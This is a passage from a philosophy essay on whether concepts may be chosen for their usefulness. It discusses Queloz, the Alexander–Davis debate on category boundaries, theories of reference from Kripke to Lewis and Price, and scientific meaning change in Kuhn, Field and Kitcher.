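*The Ethics of Conceptualization* also replies to Simion, who argues that because a bribe is the wrong kind of reason to believe something, practical benefits must be the wrong kind of reason to revise a concept. The book rejects this inference because reasons for belief and reasons for concept use operate at different levels. If you are losing a board game for the fifth time to a player who always moves first, your belief that you are losing should depend only on the state of the board. The unfairness of the rule still matters a great deal to the people who design the game. Similarly, someone can insist on evidence for every belief about deer while choosing the concept *deer* partly on practical grounds.

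Simion could reply that game designers invent what their rules govern, whereas zoologists don't invent deer. Queloz grants that her view is most plausible for natural kinds. But he points out that even there, people have wanted the concept for hunting, cooking and religion as well as for taxonomy. He adds that epistemic reasons alone can't settle the choice between concepts, since different concepts make different knowledge available, and something has to make one kind of knowledge more worth having than another. Simion's notion of epistemic loss faced the same difficulty.

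A different worry about moral concepts is that if people should use the concept of moral rightness because it serves their concerns, it may seem that they should do what is right for selfish reasons. Queloz replies that the value of a concept is distinct from the value of what it is a concept of. A society may benefit from the concept of a promise because people who use it keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. They keep a promise because they made it, while the benefit to everyone is a reason for having the concept. The concerns don't have to be selfish either, since people also care about fairness and about others.

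### Scott Alexander and Zack Davis on category boundaries

A similar dispute took place online, largely outside academic philosophy. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that people may draw the boundaries of categories to serve human ends. He imagined a biologist telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon could answer that his officials manage whales and fish together because catching either takes boats, and that he isn't interested in the animals' ancestry. Alexander compared categories to national borders, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. He applied this to gender, arguing that people should classify transgender people as they ask because doing so burdens others little and can spare transgender people great suffering.

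Alexander conceded that the individual facts are not up to us. Whales have hair and live in the sea whatever anyone calls them. But he claimed that once people agree on all such facts, no further fact determines whether a whale is a fish.

Zack Davis replied on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) and *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), arguing mostly in general terms rather than about gender. He noted that people use categories to infer what they haven't observed from what they have. Someone who hears that an animal is a fish, for example, will expect it to have gills. If speakers move a boundary for a reason unrelated to prediction, listeners will keep drawing the usual inferences, and some will be false. In the later post, he argued that people with shared interests have no reason to prefer a less informative way of communicating,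 so someone who does is probably trying to influence others' beliefs by means other than informing them.

Suppose a shop has 100 eggs less than a week old, of which 2 are bad, and 50 older eggs, of which 25 are bad. It calls only the first group "fresh". The owner then starts calling all 150 eggs "fresh", which helps to sell the old ones. Now 27 of the 150 "fresh" eggs, or 18%, are bad. Customers who don't know about the change still expect 2% to be bad, so the new use of the word misleads them. If the owner announces the change, they will expect 18% and have no false belief, but they can no longer use the word to avoid the old eggs.

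Announcing a new boundary therefore removes the deception but not the loss of information. Davis's case is strongest when speakers rely on listeners not to notice the change, or when people know about the change but still draw the old inferences out of habit. It is weaker when everyone knows where the boundary is and wants it there. For example, most legal systems count people as adults from a fixed birthday, although some seventeen-year-olds are more mature than some thirty-year-olds. A boundary based on maturity would be more informative about how people behave, but officials could not apply it consistently.

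In another post, *Schelling Categories, and Simple Membership Tests* (2019), Davis conceded that people who need to coordinate may prefer a category with a simple test to a more predictive one. He also accepted that people who care about different features will reasonably sort the same things differently. This comes close to Alexander's point about Solomon, whose category helps his officials predict what they will need to catch a whale. Davis and Alexander still disagree about whether the distress a classification causes is a legitimate reason for moving its boundary.

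On Queloz's account, distress can be such a reason, but so can the harm that Davis describes, because nearly everyone needs to be able to rely on what other people say. Neither automatically overrides the other. How much a change would mislead people depends on what they infer from the word, whether they know about the change, and whether they have other words for the distinctions they need. These vary between categories, so an argument about categories in general can't settle a dispute about a particular one.

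### Conflicting needs, bad needs and the terms that describe them

People's needs conflict. Queloz accepts that a concept can have authority for one group and not for another, because authority is a relation between a concept, its users and a concern they would endorse. He thinks it can be an objective fact that this relation holds. Disagreement may even give some concepts authority for everyone. For example, citizens with opposed aims all have reason to use a concept of liberty that lets the losers of a vote say what they have lost.

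That reply works less well when people must share one definition. In 1997 the animal scientist David Fraser and colleagues distinguished three concerns behind the concept of animal welfare: that animals should function well, feel well, and be able to lead natural lives. A caged hen may be healthy and well fed but unable to forage or bathe in dust. A farmer who cares about healthy stock and a shopper who cares about natural behaviour will want different concepts, yet a welfare law has to adopt some standard for both. With Queloz's account, we can work out which concept each of them has reason to use, but not whose reasons should prevail.

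The hen also has needs, but it doesn't use concepts, so it is not among those whose concerns give the concept authority. Queloz can say that people's concerns include concern for animals, and that a concept can serve human concerns without being about human beings. This gives people who care about hens a reason to use a demanding concept of welfare, but gives none to someone who would remain indifferent to hens after careful reflection.

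Needs can also be bad, or come from bad circumstances. Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society who stays safe by being seen as a "real man". The concept of a "real man" serves his concern for safety, so he has some reason to use it. But it frustrates his other concerns, such as living honestly, and he may decide to use it only as far as his safety requires. The requirement that people endorse their concerns on reflection also excludes concerns they would lose if they learned how they acquired them, as when an oppressor has deceived people into wanting what harms them.

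This helps less with someone who benefits from oppression and would calmly endorse it. A member of a high caste might reflect for years and still want to preserve the hierarchy. On Queloz's account, caste concepts then have some authority for that person. Others can still give their own moral reasons for saying that the person is wrong to think in those terms, but they can't show that the person has overlooked a reason everyone shares. Many philosophers will find this unacceptable. The joint-carving view doesn't obviously do better. In a society organised by caste, a person's caste may be an excellent guide to their occupation, income and choice of spouse, so the division may be real, but that doesn't give anyone a good reason to uphold it.

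Finally, people have to use concepts to say what they need. Someone who defends the concept of health by saying that people need to avoid illness has assumed most of what was in question. Queloz warns against defending a concept by reasons that only its engaged users would recognise. He avoids this in his model of honour, where he describes theft, property and weak institutions without mentioning honour, so someone who thinks honour is a foolish idea can still understand why cattle owners had a use for it.

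However, the model relies on the concept of property, and a critic could ask what justifies that concept. Queloz could answer by describing the needs behind property in other terms. He could do the same for any other concept in question, but never for all of them at once. The joint-carving view faces the same limitation, since nobody can describe the structure of the world without concepts. But needs can be distorted in a special way, because the concepts people grow up with can shape what they want. People raised in an honour culture may sincerely report that they need to avenge insults, and may keep endorsing that need as long as they think about it in terms of honour.

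## What usefulness implies for reference

A need can give people a reason to use a concept without determining what the concept applies to. Someone may measure a table in metres rather than feet because the arithmetic is easier, but the choice doesn't change the table's length. C. I. Lewis and Carnap thought of classification in roughly this way. Their view assumes that something other than usefulness determines what a concept applies to, but some philosophers think usefulness itself does. If those philosophers are right, judging concepts by their usefulness might seem to make truth a matter of usefulness too.

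### Water on Earth and Twin Earth

Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Saul Kripke argued against this in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose someone has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. The description fits Schmidt, but a speaker who says "Gödel" still seems to be talking about Gödel. Kripke's explanation was that people gave Gödel the name and passed it on, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. On this *causal-historical* view, a name refers to whatever was first given the name, even if its present users are badly mistaken about it.

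Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water" in the 1970s. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there drink and call "water" is not H₂O. It fills their rivers too, but it has a long chemical formula that he abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences, said the same things about "water" and used it for the same purposes. Putnam thought that the person on Earth was nonetheless talking about H₂O and the double about XYZ. If a spaceship had brought some XYZ to Earth then, anyone who called it "water" would have been wrong, although no chemist could have shown this for decades.

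If Putnam is right, a concept's function, at least as its users would describe it, doesn't determine its reference, because the two words had the same function. The usefulness view can accept this, because people in 1750 had excellent reasons to have a concept for the liquid in their rivers, and those reasons didn't depend on knowing what the liquid was made of.

People's needs may still influence what kind of thing a word refers to. A glass of water is also a glass of liquid and a drink, so pointing at it and saying "water" doesn't settle which kind the word names. Philosophers usually answer that speakers intend to name the kind that explains how the sample looks and behaves. That intention reflects an interest in explanation. A community that cared only about quenching its thirst might have had a word that covered both H₂O and XYZ.

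David Chalmers and Frank Jackson hold that anyone who has the concept *water*, on either planet, grasps that "water" applies to H₂O if the liquid in the rivers turns out to be H₂O, and to XYZ if it turns out to be XYZ. The speakers' surroundings differ, and these determine which case is actual for them. Brigandt (2013), in *A Critique of David Chalmers' and Frank Jackson's Account of Concepts*, doubts that people grasp so much in advance, since scientists often can't say how they would apply a term after discoveries they haven't yet imagined.

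Brigandt's main example, the word "gene", also shows how aims can influence reference in practice. Some cells copy several separate stretches of DNA, possibly from different chromosomes, and join the copies to make a single protein. Biologists can count these stretches as several genes or as one scattered gene. Brigandt thinks their choice depends partly on what they are trying to explain, so two biologists discussing the same DNA may refer to different things by "gene". But their aims alone don't determine the answer. At one much-studied site, research on inherited traits in the 1970s pointed to five genes, and molecular research in the 1980s found four. The two groups of researchers wanted different things from the concept, but neither could choose how many genes it would find.

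### Success semantics

Other philosophers give usefulness a much larger part in fixing what thoughts are about. Frank Ramsey suggested how in his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). He considered a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, and otherwise the chicken is passing up food. Ramsey proposed that this makes the chicken's behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. Usefulness helps to determine which fact about the caterpillars would make the belief true, but it doesn't itself make the belief true.

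Ramsey offered this account for simple beliefs like the chicken's and treated the beliefs that people express in words differently. J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990, as Nanay (2012) explains in *Success semantics*. On Whyte's theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief leads to will fulfil the believer's desires, no matter which desires those are.

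González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of a person who believes there is water in a flask and drinks from it to quench their thirst. To see how the theory works, suppose that we don't yet know what this person believes, but we do know how the belief would make them act:

- If they were thirsty, they would drink from the flask.
- If they wanted to put out a small fire, they would pour the contents over it.
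- If they wanted to rinse something sticky off their hands, they would pour the contents over their hands.

The first action would succeed if the flask contained water, juice, or brandy mixed with water. The second rules out anything that burns, and the third rules out juice. As we add more desires, water becomes the only content that would make every action succeed, so the person believes that the flask contains water.

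XYZ would pass all these tests too, so success semantics makes it harder to explain why someone on Earth in 1750 would have been wrong to call XYZ "water". A defender can reply that people also want water itself, and that XYZ would not fulfil this desire, but must then explain what makes it a desire for H₂O.

Most actions also depend on several beliefs. Someone who wants a biscuit may go to the kitchen because they believe that the biscuits are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen. If the second belief is false, they will fail even though the first is true. The standard reply, which Nanay compares to solving simultaneous equations, is that the belief about the biscuits combines with different beliefs to produce different actions, and its truth condition is what it contributes to the success of all of them.

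A harder problem is that people can fail even when everything they believe is true. The cupboard may be locked, or the flask may have a hole in it, without the person having any belief about locks or holes. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay argues that adding this belief doesn't help. If it is whatever people need to believe to be willing to act, it is enough for them to think they have a chance of succeeding, and they can think that truly and still fail. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

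Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel proposed that people have implicit beliefs about obstacles, and that acting successfully would justify them in forming these beliefs. González de Prado Salas points out that Whyte's theory needs a false belief to explain failure, as when the flask has a hole in it, and a person who has just failed to drink is hardly justified in believing that there was no hole. Nanay prefers to return to Ramsey's modest version and limit the theory to the simple mental states that directly guide bodily movements. González de Prado Salas thinks unforeseen obstacles are a problem even for this version. Truth probably can't guarantee success when people don't know everything relevant to what they do, so the theory probably needs a weaker link between truth and success.

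Success can also come by luck. González de Prado Salas describes someone who believes that a four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte replies that all the actions a belief might lead to will succeed only if the belief is true, even if some of them can succeed when it is false. If a friend had planned to meet this person on the train and relied on them for the departure time, the friend would have missed it.

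The same reply deals with many useful falsehoods. A hiker who believes that every snake is venomous will stay safe, but will fail if asked to find a harmless one for a school. Falsely believing that you will recover from an illness may also help, by making you calmer and so improving your chances a little. Success semantics doesn't count this benefit, because it comes from having the belief, not from the success of actions based on it. As with the billionaire's bribe to use *grue*, the theorist has to say which benefits matter.

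People also act on beliefs they aren't sure of. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) uses the example of Ida, who thinks a proposition is as likely as not. She accepts a bet that costs her nothing and pays $500 if the proposition is false. Accepting the bet gets her the money she wants if the proposition is false, but her half-belief is still not a belief that it is false. A defender of success semantics could appeal to what Ida would do if she were certain, but this assumes that we can already tell which certainty corresponds to her half-belief.

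We normally explain people's success by saying that their beliefs were true. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* notes that theories like Whyte's instead explain truth by success. Peter Godfrey-Smith has objected that this ties content too closely to success for content to explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that content can still explain it. This seems right for particular cases. A key is the right one for a lock because it would open that lock, but the fact that Anna brought the right key still explains how she got into the house today.

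### Teleosemantics and the frog

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory needs no guarantee because it relies on past success. It is a form of *teleosemantics*, the view that a representation's content depends on its biological function, which in turn depends on what natural selection favoured the representation for.

Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*. Some monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. *Teleosemantics* explains that monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. A call is true if the response to it would help the consumers survive in the situation they are in. Looking up is no help against a snake, so an eagle call given for a snake is false. *Millikan's teleosemantic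 machinery* adds that a representation can also be directive, in which case the consumer's job is to make the world match it. Millikan thinks the simplest representations, such as these calls, both describe a situation and direct a response.

The producer and consumer can be parts of one animal. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, cells in its visual system (the producer) fire, and the mechanism that controls its tongue (the consumer) makes the frog snap at the thing. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive because it often caught food, and this explains why frogs have the mechanism today. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore represents food. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, even if it lives in a laboratory where people roll pellets past it all day, because swallowing pellets never helped frogs survive.

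A representation can be useful even if it is usually false. Suppose that one rustle in twenty is a fox, that running away uses 1 unit of a rabbit's energy, and that a rabbit that stays put when there is a fox loses the equivalent of 100 units. A rabbit that runs from every rustle loses 1 unit each time, whereas one that never runs loses an average of 100/20 = 5. Selection will favour rabbits that run from every rustle. If the signal that makes them run represents a fox, it is false nineteen times out of twenty. It represents a fox because running helped only when there was one. Millikan can therefore say that a signal's past usefulness fixes what it represents, without implying that useful signals are true.

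However, there are other ways to describe what selection favoured in frogs. Most of the small dark moving things around their ancestors were flies, and the flies were food. Jerry Fodor objected that selection favours the same frogs whichever description we use. The descriptions matter because they disagree about when the frog is mistaken:

| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
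|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark beetle it can digest | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

Millikan takes the frog's signal to mean "food" because beetles would have nourished ancestral frogs as well as flies did, and the prey's dark color contributed nothing to the nourishment. But Karen Neander has argued for something closer to "small dark moving thing", because this is what the frog's visual system can detect, and scientists who study how frogs see use descriptions of that kind. She therefore has to accept that the frog's eyes haven't misled it when it snaps at a pellet.

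Even "food" could mean anything nutritious, anything that contains protein, or anything nutritious and not poisonous. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* concludes that Millikan's framework narrows the indeterminacy without removing it. Perhaps this is acceptable for frogs, whose thoughts may not be precise enough for one of these answers to be correct. It would be less acceptable for people, who can tell flies from food. But people also make inferences from their representations. Someone who believes that there is a fly in the room will infer that it has wings and may lay eggs, and would give up the belief if they found out that it was a beetle. A theory that takes these inferences into account has more information for determining what the belief is about.

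Both theories have more trouble accounting for concepts that have no practical use. Thinking about infinite sets didn't help our ancestors survive, and few desires depend on how large such sets are. A defender of success semantics might appeal to the desire to write down a true answer in an examination, but this would presuppose the notion of truth that the theory is meant to explain. Millikan answers that selection can favour a general capacity, whose products then have functions of their own. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon sits on, so a particular pattern can have the function of matching a sofa even if no chameleon has sat on one before. Selection may similarly have favoured a capacity to form new concepts. This is plausible, but a mathematician's concept of infinity doesn't match anything nearby the way a chameleon's skin matches a sofa, so we still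 need an account of what the capacity is supposed to achieve in such a case.

A concept's past usefulness can also differ from its present usefulness. Queloz rejected past selection as a reason to keep a concept, because the concept might have spread by serving an oppressive regime. He could still accept past selection as an account of what the concept refers to. If caste terms spread because they kept certain families in power, that might help explain whom the terms apply to, and people would still be free to stop using them.

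### Putnam's argument and David Lewis's answer

Putnam later argued that reference is far less determinate than his Twin Earth example had suggested. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) reconstructs the argument, starting with an unproblematic case. A detective says that someone called "Jack the Ripper" committed certain murders, and thereby gives the name to whoever did, if anyone did. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. Lewis then asks what would happen if we tried to explain the reference of all our words in the same way, by saying that they refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true.

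It would then be very hard for the theory to be false. Suppose the world contains only a rock, a puddle and a tree, and our theory is that there are exactly two cats and exactly one mat, no cat is a mat, and each cat is on the mat. If "cat" applies to the rock and the puddle, "mat" applies to the tree, and "is on" relates the rock and the puddle to the tree, then every sentence in the theory is true, although this world contains no cats. Any consistent theory comes out true under some such interpretation, as long as there are enough things in the world. Putnam called this his *model-theoretic argument*, after the branch of logic that studies interpretations. Lewis points out that it uses hardly any of that logic and that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had anticipated it in 1928.

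Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. Someone who judges theories, as well as concepts, by how well they serve us might welcome this conclusion. Lewis finds it incredible and infers that there must be some further constraint on reference.

An obvious candidate is the causal constraint that "cat" must refer to things that cause us to use the word. Putnam replies that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" to the theory, we can find a strange interpretation of "cause" that makes it true too. Lewis answers that Putnam misunderstands the proposal, which requires that cats really do cause people to use the word, not that some interpretation makes the sentence about causation true. He thinks the mistake is tempting because we suppose that we can make our words refer however we like.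 "Referring isn't just something we do," he writes. People can decide to introduce a word and decide what to use it for, but whether they succeed at either depends on more than their decisions.

Lewis looks for the constraint in the things that words refer to. He thinks some classes are more *eligible* than others to be referents, because they correspond more closely to natural properties. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. The class of cats is far from fundamental physics, but a class of randomly chosen objects is much further. Other philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism*, because natural properties seem to attract our words.

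On Lewis's account, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances the truth of what people say against the eligibility of the referents. In the world of the rock, the puddle and the tree, the strange interpretation makes the whole theory true but gives "cat" a gerrymandered referent. "Cat" may therefore still mean cats, in which case the theory is false. This also explains why "green" refers to green things, even though everything anyone has said so far about green emeralds would be just as true of grue ones. Since eligibility is only one consideration, people can still talk about grue things if they define the word clearly enough.

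Lewis's account leaves some indeterminacy. The balance between truth and eligibility is vague, so more than one interpretation may strike it equally well, and Lewis thinks a sensible realist won't demand perfect determinacy. For example, he notes that a rabbit seems hardly more eligible than the collection of all its attached parts. He also takes the reality of natural properties as given, an assumption some philosophers reject. Bas van Fraassen, in his own *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it requires a real division between natural classes and arbitrary ones.

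Success semantics offers a different way to exclude the strange interpretation. People who believed there were two cats nearby would try to stroke one, and in a world of rocks, puddles and trees they would fail. So an interpretation that makes their belief true doesn't give the condition under which their actions would succeed. Putnam could reply that "succeed" needs an interpretation too, but Lewis's answer also works here, because the constraint concerns people's success, not a sentence about it.

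This doesn't mean function can replace natural properties altogether. All the selection that shaped our colour vision happened before the year 3000, so every green leaf involved was also grue. A defender of teleosemantics who says the leaves mattered because they were green, and not because they were grue, needs an account of which properties explain things. Natural properties, or causal structure of the kind Boyd described, would provide one.

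### Price on doing without reference

Huw Price thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for a special relation between words and the world. Philosophers have long found it hard to say how values, numbers and probabilities fit into the world that physics describes. Price thinks this difficulty comes from assuming that "good", "seven" and "probable" must each stand for something, and then searching for that thing. In a reply to critics, Price (2014) explains that he objects to reference as a *substantial* relation, one that could help explain something. He can still say that "cat" refers to cats, since everyone who understands the word will agree.

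His alternative is to treat people as natural creatures and ask why they talk as they do. For example, people often have to act without knowing what will happen, so they need a way to express how confident they are and to compare their confidence with other people's. This need helps to explain why they talk about probabilities, and the explanation doesn't have to start by saying what probabilities are. Knowles (2026), in *Revisiting the Price-Rorty debate*, says that such explanations will often appeal to function and genealogy, and that Price thinks no other substantive account of our vocabularies is available. Craig's story about good informants is an explanation of this kind, although Craig didn't use it to argue against reference.

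Price doesn't regard this as a retreat from science. In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, he treats the claim that words represent things as a hypothesis about language that scientific study could refute. Simon Blackburn had explained in a similar way why moral claims take the form of statements and why people call them true. Price extends this approach to all statements, including those about cats and electrons, and calls his view *global expressivism*.

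The controversial step is extending the account of frogs to language. People talk about cats largely because there are cats around, and a good explanation of their talk has to mention this. Price accepts that some of our words and mental states track features of our surroundings, much as a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in a tank. He denies that statements in general get their content from tracking, since people also use moral and mathematical statements in arguments without tracking any such features. He and Millikan are therefore closer on simple signals than one might expect, but they still disagree about whether the account extends to language.

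Critics have also argued that we need a stronger notion of truth to explain why people with true beliefs tend to succeed. *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn, 2021) traces this objection to Putnam and describes the usual reply. Suppose Anna catches her train because she believes that it leaves at four and her belief is true. We lose nothing if we say instead that she catches it because she believes that it leaves at four and it does. Critics answer that the new version covers only Anna, whereas the original belonged to a general pattern. As *Truth* (Gamester, 2017) explains, philosophers who think truth is a thin notion reply that the word "true" is just a device for stating such generalisations, much as Ramsey held that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" says no more than that Caesar was murdered. The reply works for each journey, but it is still disputed whether it also explains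 why the pattern holds.

### What the usefulness view needs, permits and excludes

The usefulness view needs Queloz's distinction between reasons for concept use and reasons for belief. People may adopt the concept *water* because it helps them, but this doesn't mean that a flask contains water whenever it would help them to think so. Every theory discussed here preserves this distinction. Even on success semantics, which ties content to usefulness most closely, someone dying of thirst who thinks an empty flask is full has a false belief.

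The view therefore doesn't need any particular theory of reference. It is compatible with the causal-historical theory, on which people can have good reason to use a concept while knowing very little about what it refers to. It is also compatible with success semantics and teleosemantics but doesn't depend on them, so the locked-cupboard and frog examples raised against those theories are not objections to it. It fits well with Price's approach, because both begin with what concepts do for people. But someone who accepts Price's explanations still has to ask which needs are worth serving.

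Lewis's reference magnetism is compatible with the view too, though people who hold the joint-carving view may think it supports theirs. Even if natural properties attract our words, a word with a more natural referent isn't necessarily a better word to have. "Poisonous to humans" picks out a less natural property than "contains carbon", but a forager may have much more use for it. Magnetism would threaten the view only if it were so strong that people who tried to introduce a less natural concept always ended up referring to the nearest natural property instead. They couldn't then choose the less natural concept even when it would serve them best. Lewis's own version allows that choice, as the word "grue" shows.

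The usefulness view excludes the idea that every useful belief is true. If that idea were correct, usefulness would justify beliefs in the same way that it justifies concepts, and there would be no reason to treat concepts separately.

The usefulness view is also hard to combine with a theory on which a concept always refers to whatever it would now be most useful for it to refer to, because that theory would rule out much of the view's criticism of concepts. If "planet" had always referred to whichever bodies it would be most useful for astronomers to group together, it could never have covered the wrong bodies. Astronomers could have been mistaken about which bodies were planets, but they could not have improved the concept in 2006 by changing what it applied to.

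## When a change of meaning is rational, and when it changes the subject

If astronomers improved the concept *planet* in 2006 by changing what it applied to, they may also have changed the subject. Someone who said in 1990 that Pluto is a planet and someone who says today that it isn't might both be right, each in their own sense of the word. They would then not be disagreeing, just as two people don't disagree if one says that banks lend money and the other, talking about rivers, says that banks are muddy. Philosophers of science faced this problem in the 1960s, in more important cases than Pluto's.

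### Kuhn's and Feyerabend's challenge

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that rival theories can give the same term such different meanings that nobody can compare them in the ordinary way. They called such theories *incommensurable*. One of Kuhn's examples was mass, which is conserved in Newton's physics but convertible with energy in Einstein's. Textbooks derive Newton's laws from Einstein's for speeds far below that of light, but Kuhn thought that the derived laws only look like Newton's, because "mass" still has its Einsteinian meaning in them.

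Suppose a follower of Newton says "Mass does not depend on speed" and a follower of Einstein says "Mass depends on speed". If they mean different things by "mass", they are not contradicting each other. It is then hard to see how an experiment could favour one theory over the other, or why moving from Newton to Einstein was progress rather than just a change of topic.

Kuhn came to this view partly through reading old science. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he recalls repeatedly finding passages in Aristotle, Newton, Volta and others that made no sense to him. Historians had usually ignored such passages or blamed them on error, but Kuhn thought the words had meant something else. Donald Davidson objected in 1974 that by explaining the old meanings to modern readers, Kuhn seemed to show that the two vocabularies could be compared. Kuhn later answered that someone can learn an old vocabulary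 without being able to translate it into a modern one. That may be so, but a person who has learned both is in a good position to compare the theories.

### Stable reference and its limits

Israel Scheffler, Hilary Putnam and others replied that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. If one ancient astronomer thought the morning star shone by its own light and another thought the evening star did not, they disagreed about Venus whether or not they knew it. This reply was attractive because, on the causal-historical view of reference, people with very different beliefs can refer to the same thing.

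Stable reference would explain how scientists with different definitions can contradict each other. But Brigandt points out in *The epistemic goal of a concept* that it would not explain why scientists are sometimes right to change a definition. It also can't explain cases where reference itself changes, which he thinks happens in good science too.

Weber, in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, tests the reply by asking whether "gene" already applied to the genes of bacteria and viruses in 1940, before anyone had established that those genes existed. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues had worked out the classical theory of the gene by breeding fruit flies. They identified genes by properties that included lying in a row on the chromosomes, passing to offspring in the ratios that Gregor Mendel had found in peas, and causing inherited differences when they mutate. On a causal theory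 of reference, "gene" would apply to anything that shares the hidden nature responsible for these properties. The obvious candidate is the capacity of a stretch of DNA to code for a protein or an RNA molecule, and bacterial genes have this capacity too.

But coding doesn't explain all the properties. Mendel's ratios result from how chromosomes line up and separate when an organism forms eggs or sperm. Bacteria have no chromosomes of that kind and don't show the ratios. We could drop the ratios from the list, but then it would be unclear why "gene" didn't also cover things outside the chromosomes that affect heredity. Weber concludes that nothing in the fruit-fly geneticists' practice singled out coding DNA. He adds that biologists can still be realists about their theories, because realism in biology doesn't require stable reference.

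The difficulty is partly that a gene has no inner essence comparable to the molecular structure of water. A stretch of DNA is a gene only in a cell with the machinery to use it, and genes differ greatly from one another. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell sees a more general problem for Putnam, who later distanced himself from Kripke's belief in essences. Without essences, McDowell argues, Putnam has no general notion of "the same substance" to guarantee that scientists keep referring to one thing as their theories change.

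### Field on Newton's "mass"

Special relativity has two quantities that might be what Newton called mass. A body's *proper mass*, *m*₀, is the same at every speed. Its *relativistic mass*, *m*, increases with its speed *v*:

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Newtonians held that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and also that its mass doesn't depend on its speed. If relativity is correct, the first claim is true of relativistic mass but not of proper mass, and the second is true of proper mass but not of relativistic mass. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, the two quantities differ by only five parts in a billion, so Newton had no occasion to choose between them.

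In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word denoted. He held that the word partially refers to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Under the rule he proposed, which Frost-Arnold and Beebe set out in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, a statement containing such a term is true if it is true on every way of resolving the ambiguity, false if it is false on every way, and otherwise neither.

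Take a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram that is moving at 60% of the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kilograms. Field's rule then gives these results for what a Newtonian might say:

| Statement | Of proper mass | Of relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This body's mass is more than half a kilogram | True | True | True |
| This body's mass is more than 2 kilograms | False | False | False |
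| Mass does not depend on speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on speed | False | False | False |

The last row gives Field an answer to Kuhn. A physicist who accepts relativity can say that Newton's theory as a whole is false, although neither of the two assumptions in that row is false by itself. The physicist can also say that many of Newton's statements about particular bodies were true.

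Under Field's rule, "Newton's mass is proper mass" and "Newton's mass is relativistic mass" are each neither true nor false, but together they imply that proper mass is relativistic mass, which is false. Frost-Arnold and Beebe raise this problem with a story about a man who buys an ant colony and gives the name "Charley" to what he thinks is its only big ant, when in fact there are two. They also asked people without training in philosophy to judge statements containing names like this. The answers fitted best with theories on which a confused name can refer to one or more things, and badly with theories on which it refers to nothing. This supports the general idea behind Field's view, though not every detail of his rule.

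John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that Newton's word "mass" denoted proper mass all along. Most physicists now reserve "mass" for proper mass, but their later preference is weak evidence about what the word denoted in 1700. Even if Field is right about reference, we still need to know why physicists were right to replace one concept with two.

### Kitcher's reference potentials

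Philip Kitcher assigned reference to individual uses of a word. In *Genes* (1982), he traced each use to an *initiating event*, in which someone was in causal contact with a thing or intended to refer to whatever fitted a description. A term's *reference potential* is the set of initiating events that a community accepts for it.

In an earlier paper, Kitcher had applied this idea to the chemistry of phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Joseph Priestley produced a gas by heating the red oxide of mercury, and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the phrase referred to nothing when Priestley used it for whatever fitted that description. But when he reported breathing dephlogisticated air and feeling well afterwards, he meant the gas he had breathed, which was oxygen, so his report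 was true even though his theory was wrong.

Kitcher thinks we should interpret each use of a term in whatever way best explains why the speaker said it. Scientists generally intend to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. These intentions sometimes conflict, and different ones may prevail on different occasions.

One of Kitcher's genetic examples concerns two eye colours in fruit flies, white and eosin (a pinkish orange). In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant concluded that they were due to two versions of a single gene, because in his breeding experiments he had never seen the two mutations separate through an exchange of material between chromosomes. With many more flies, he would probably have seen it. Kitcher thinks Sturtevant here meant by "gene" a piece of chromosome within which no such exchange can occur, so he was mistaken. But his mistake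 gave the word a new use, because later geneticists cited white and eosin as an example of variation within one gene, and when they did so, "gene" covered the longer piece of chromosome that contains both mutations.

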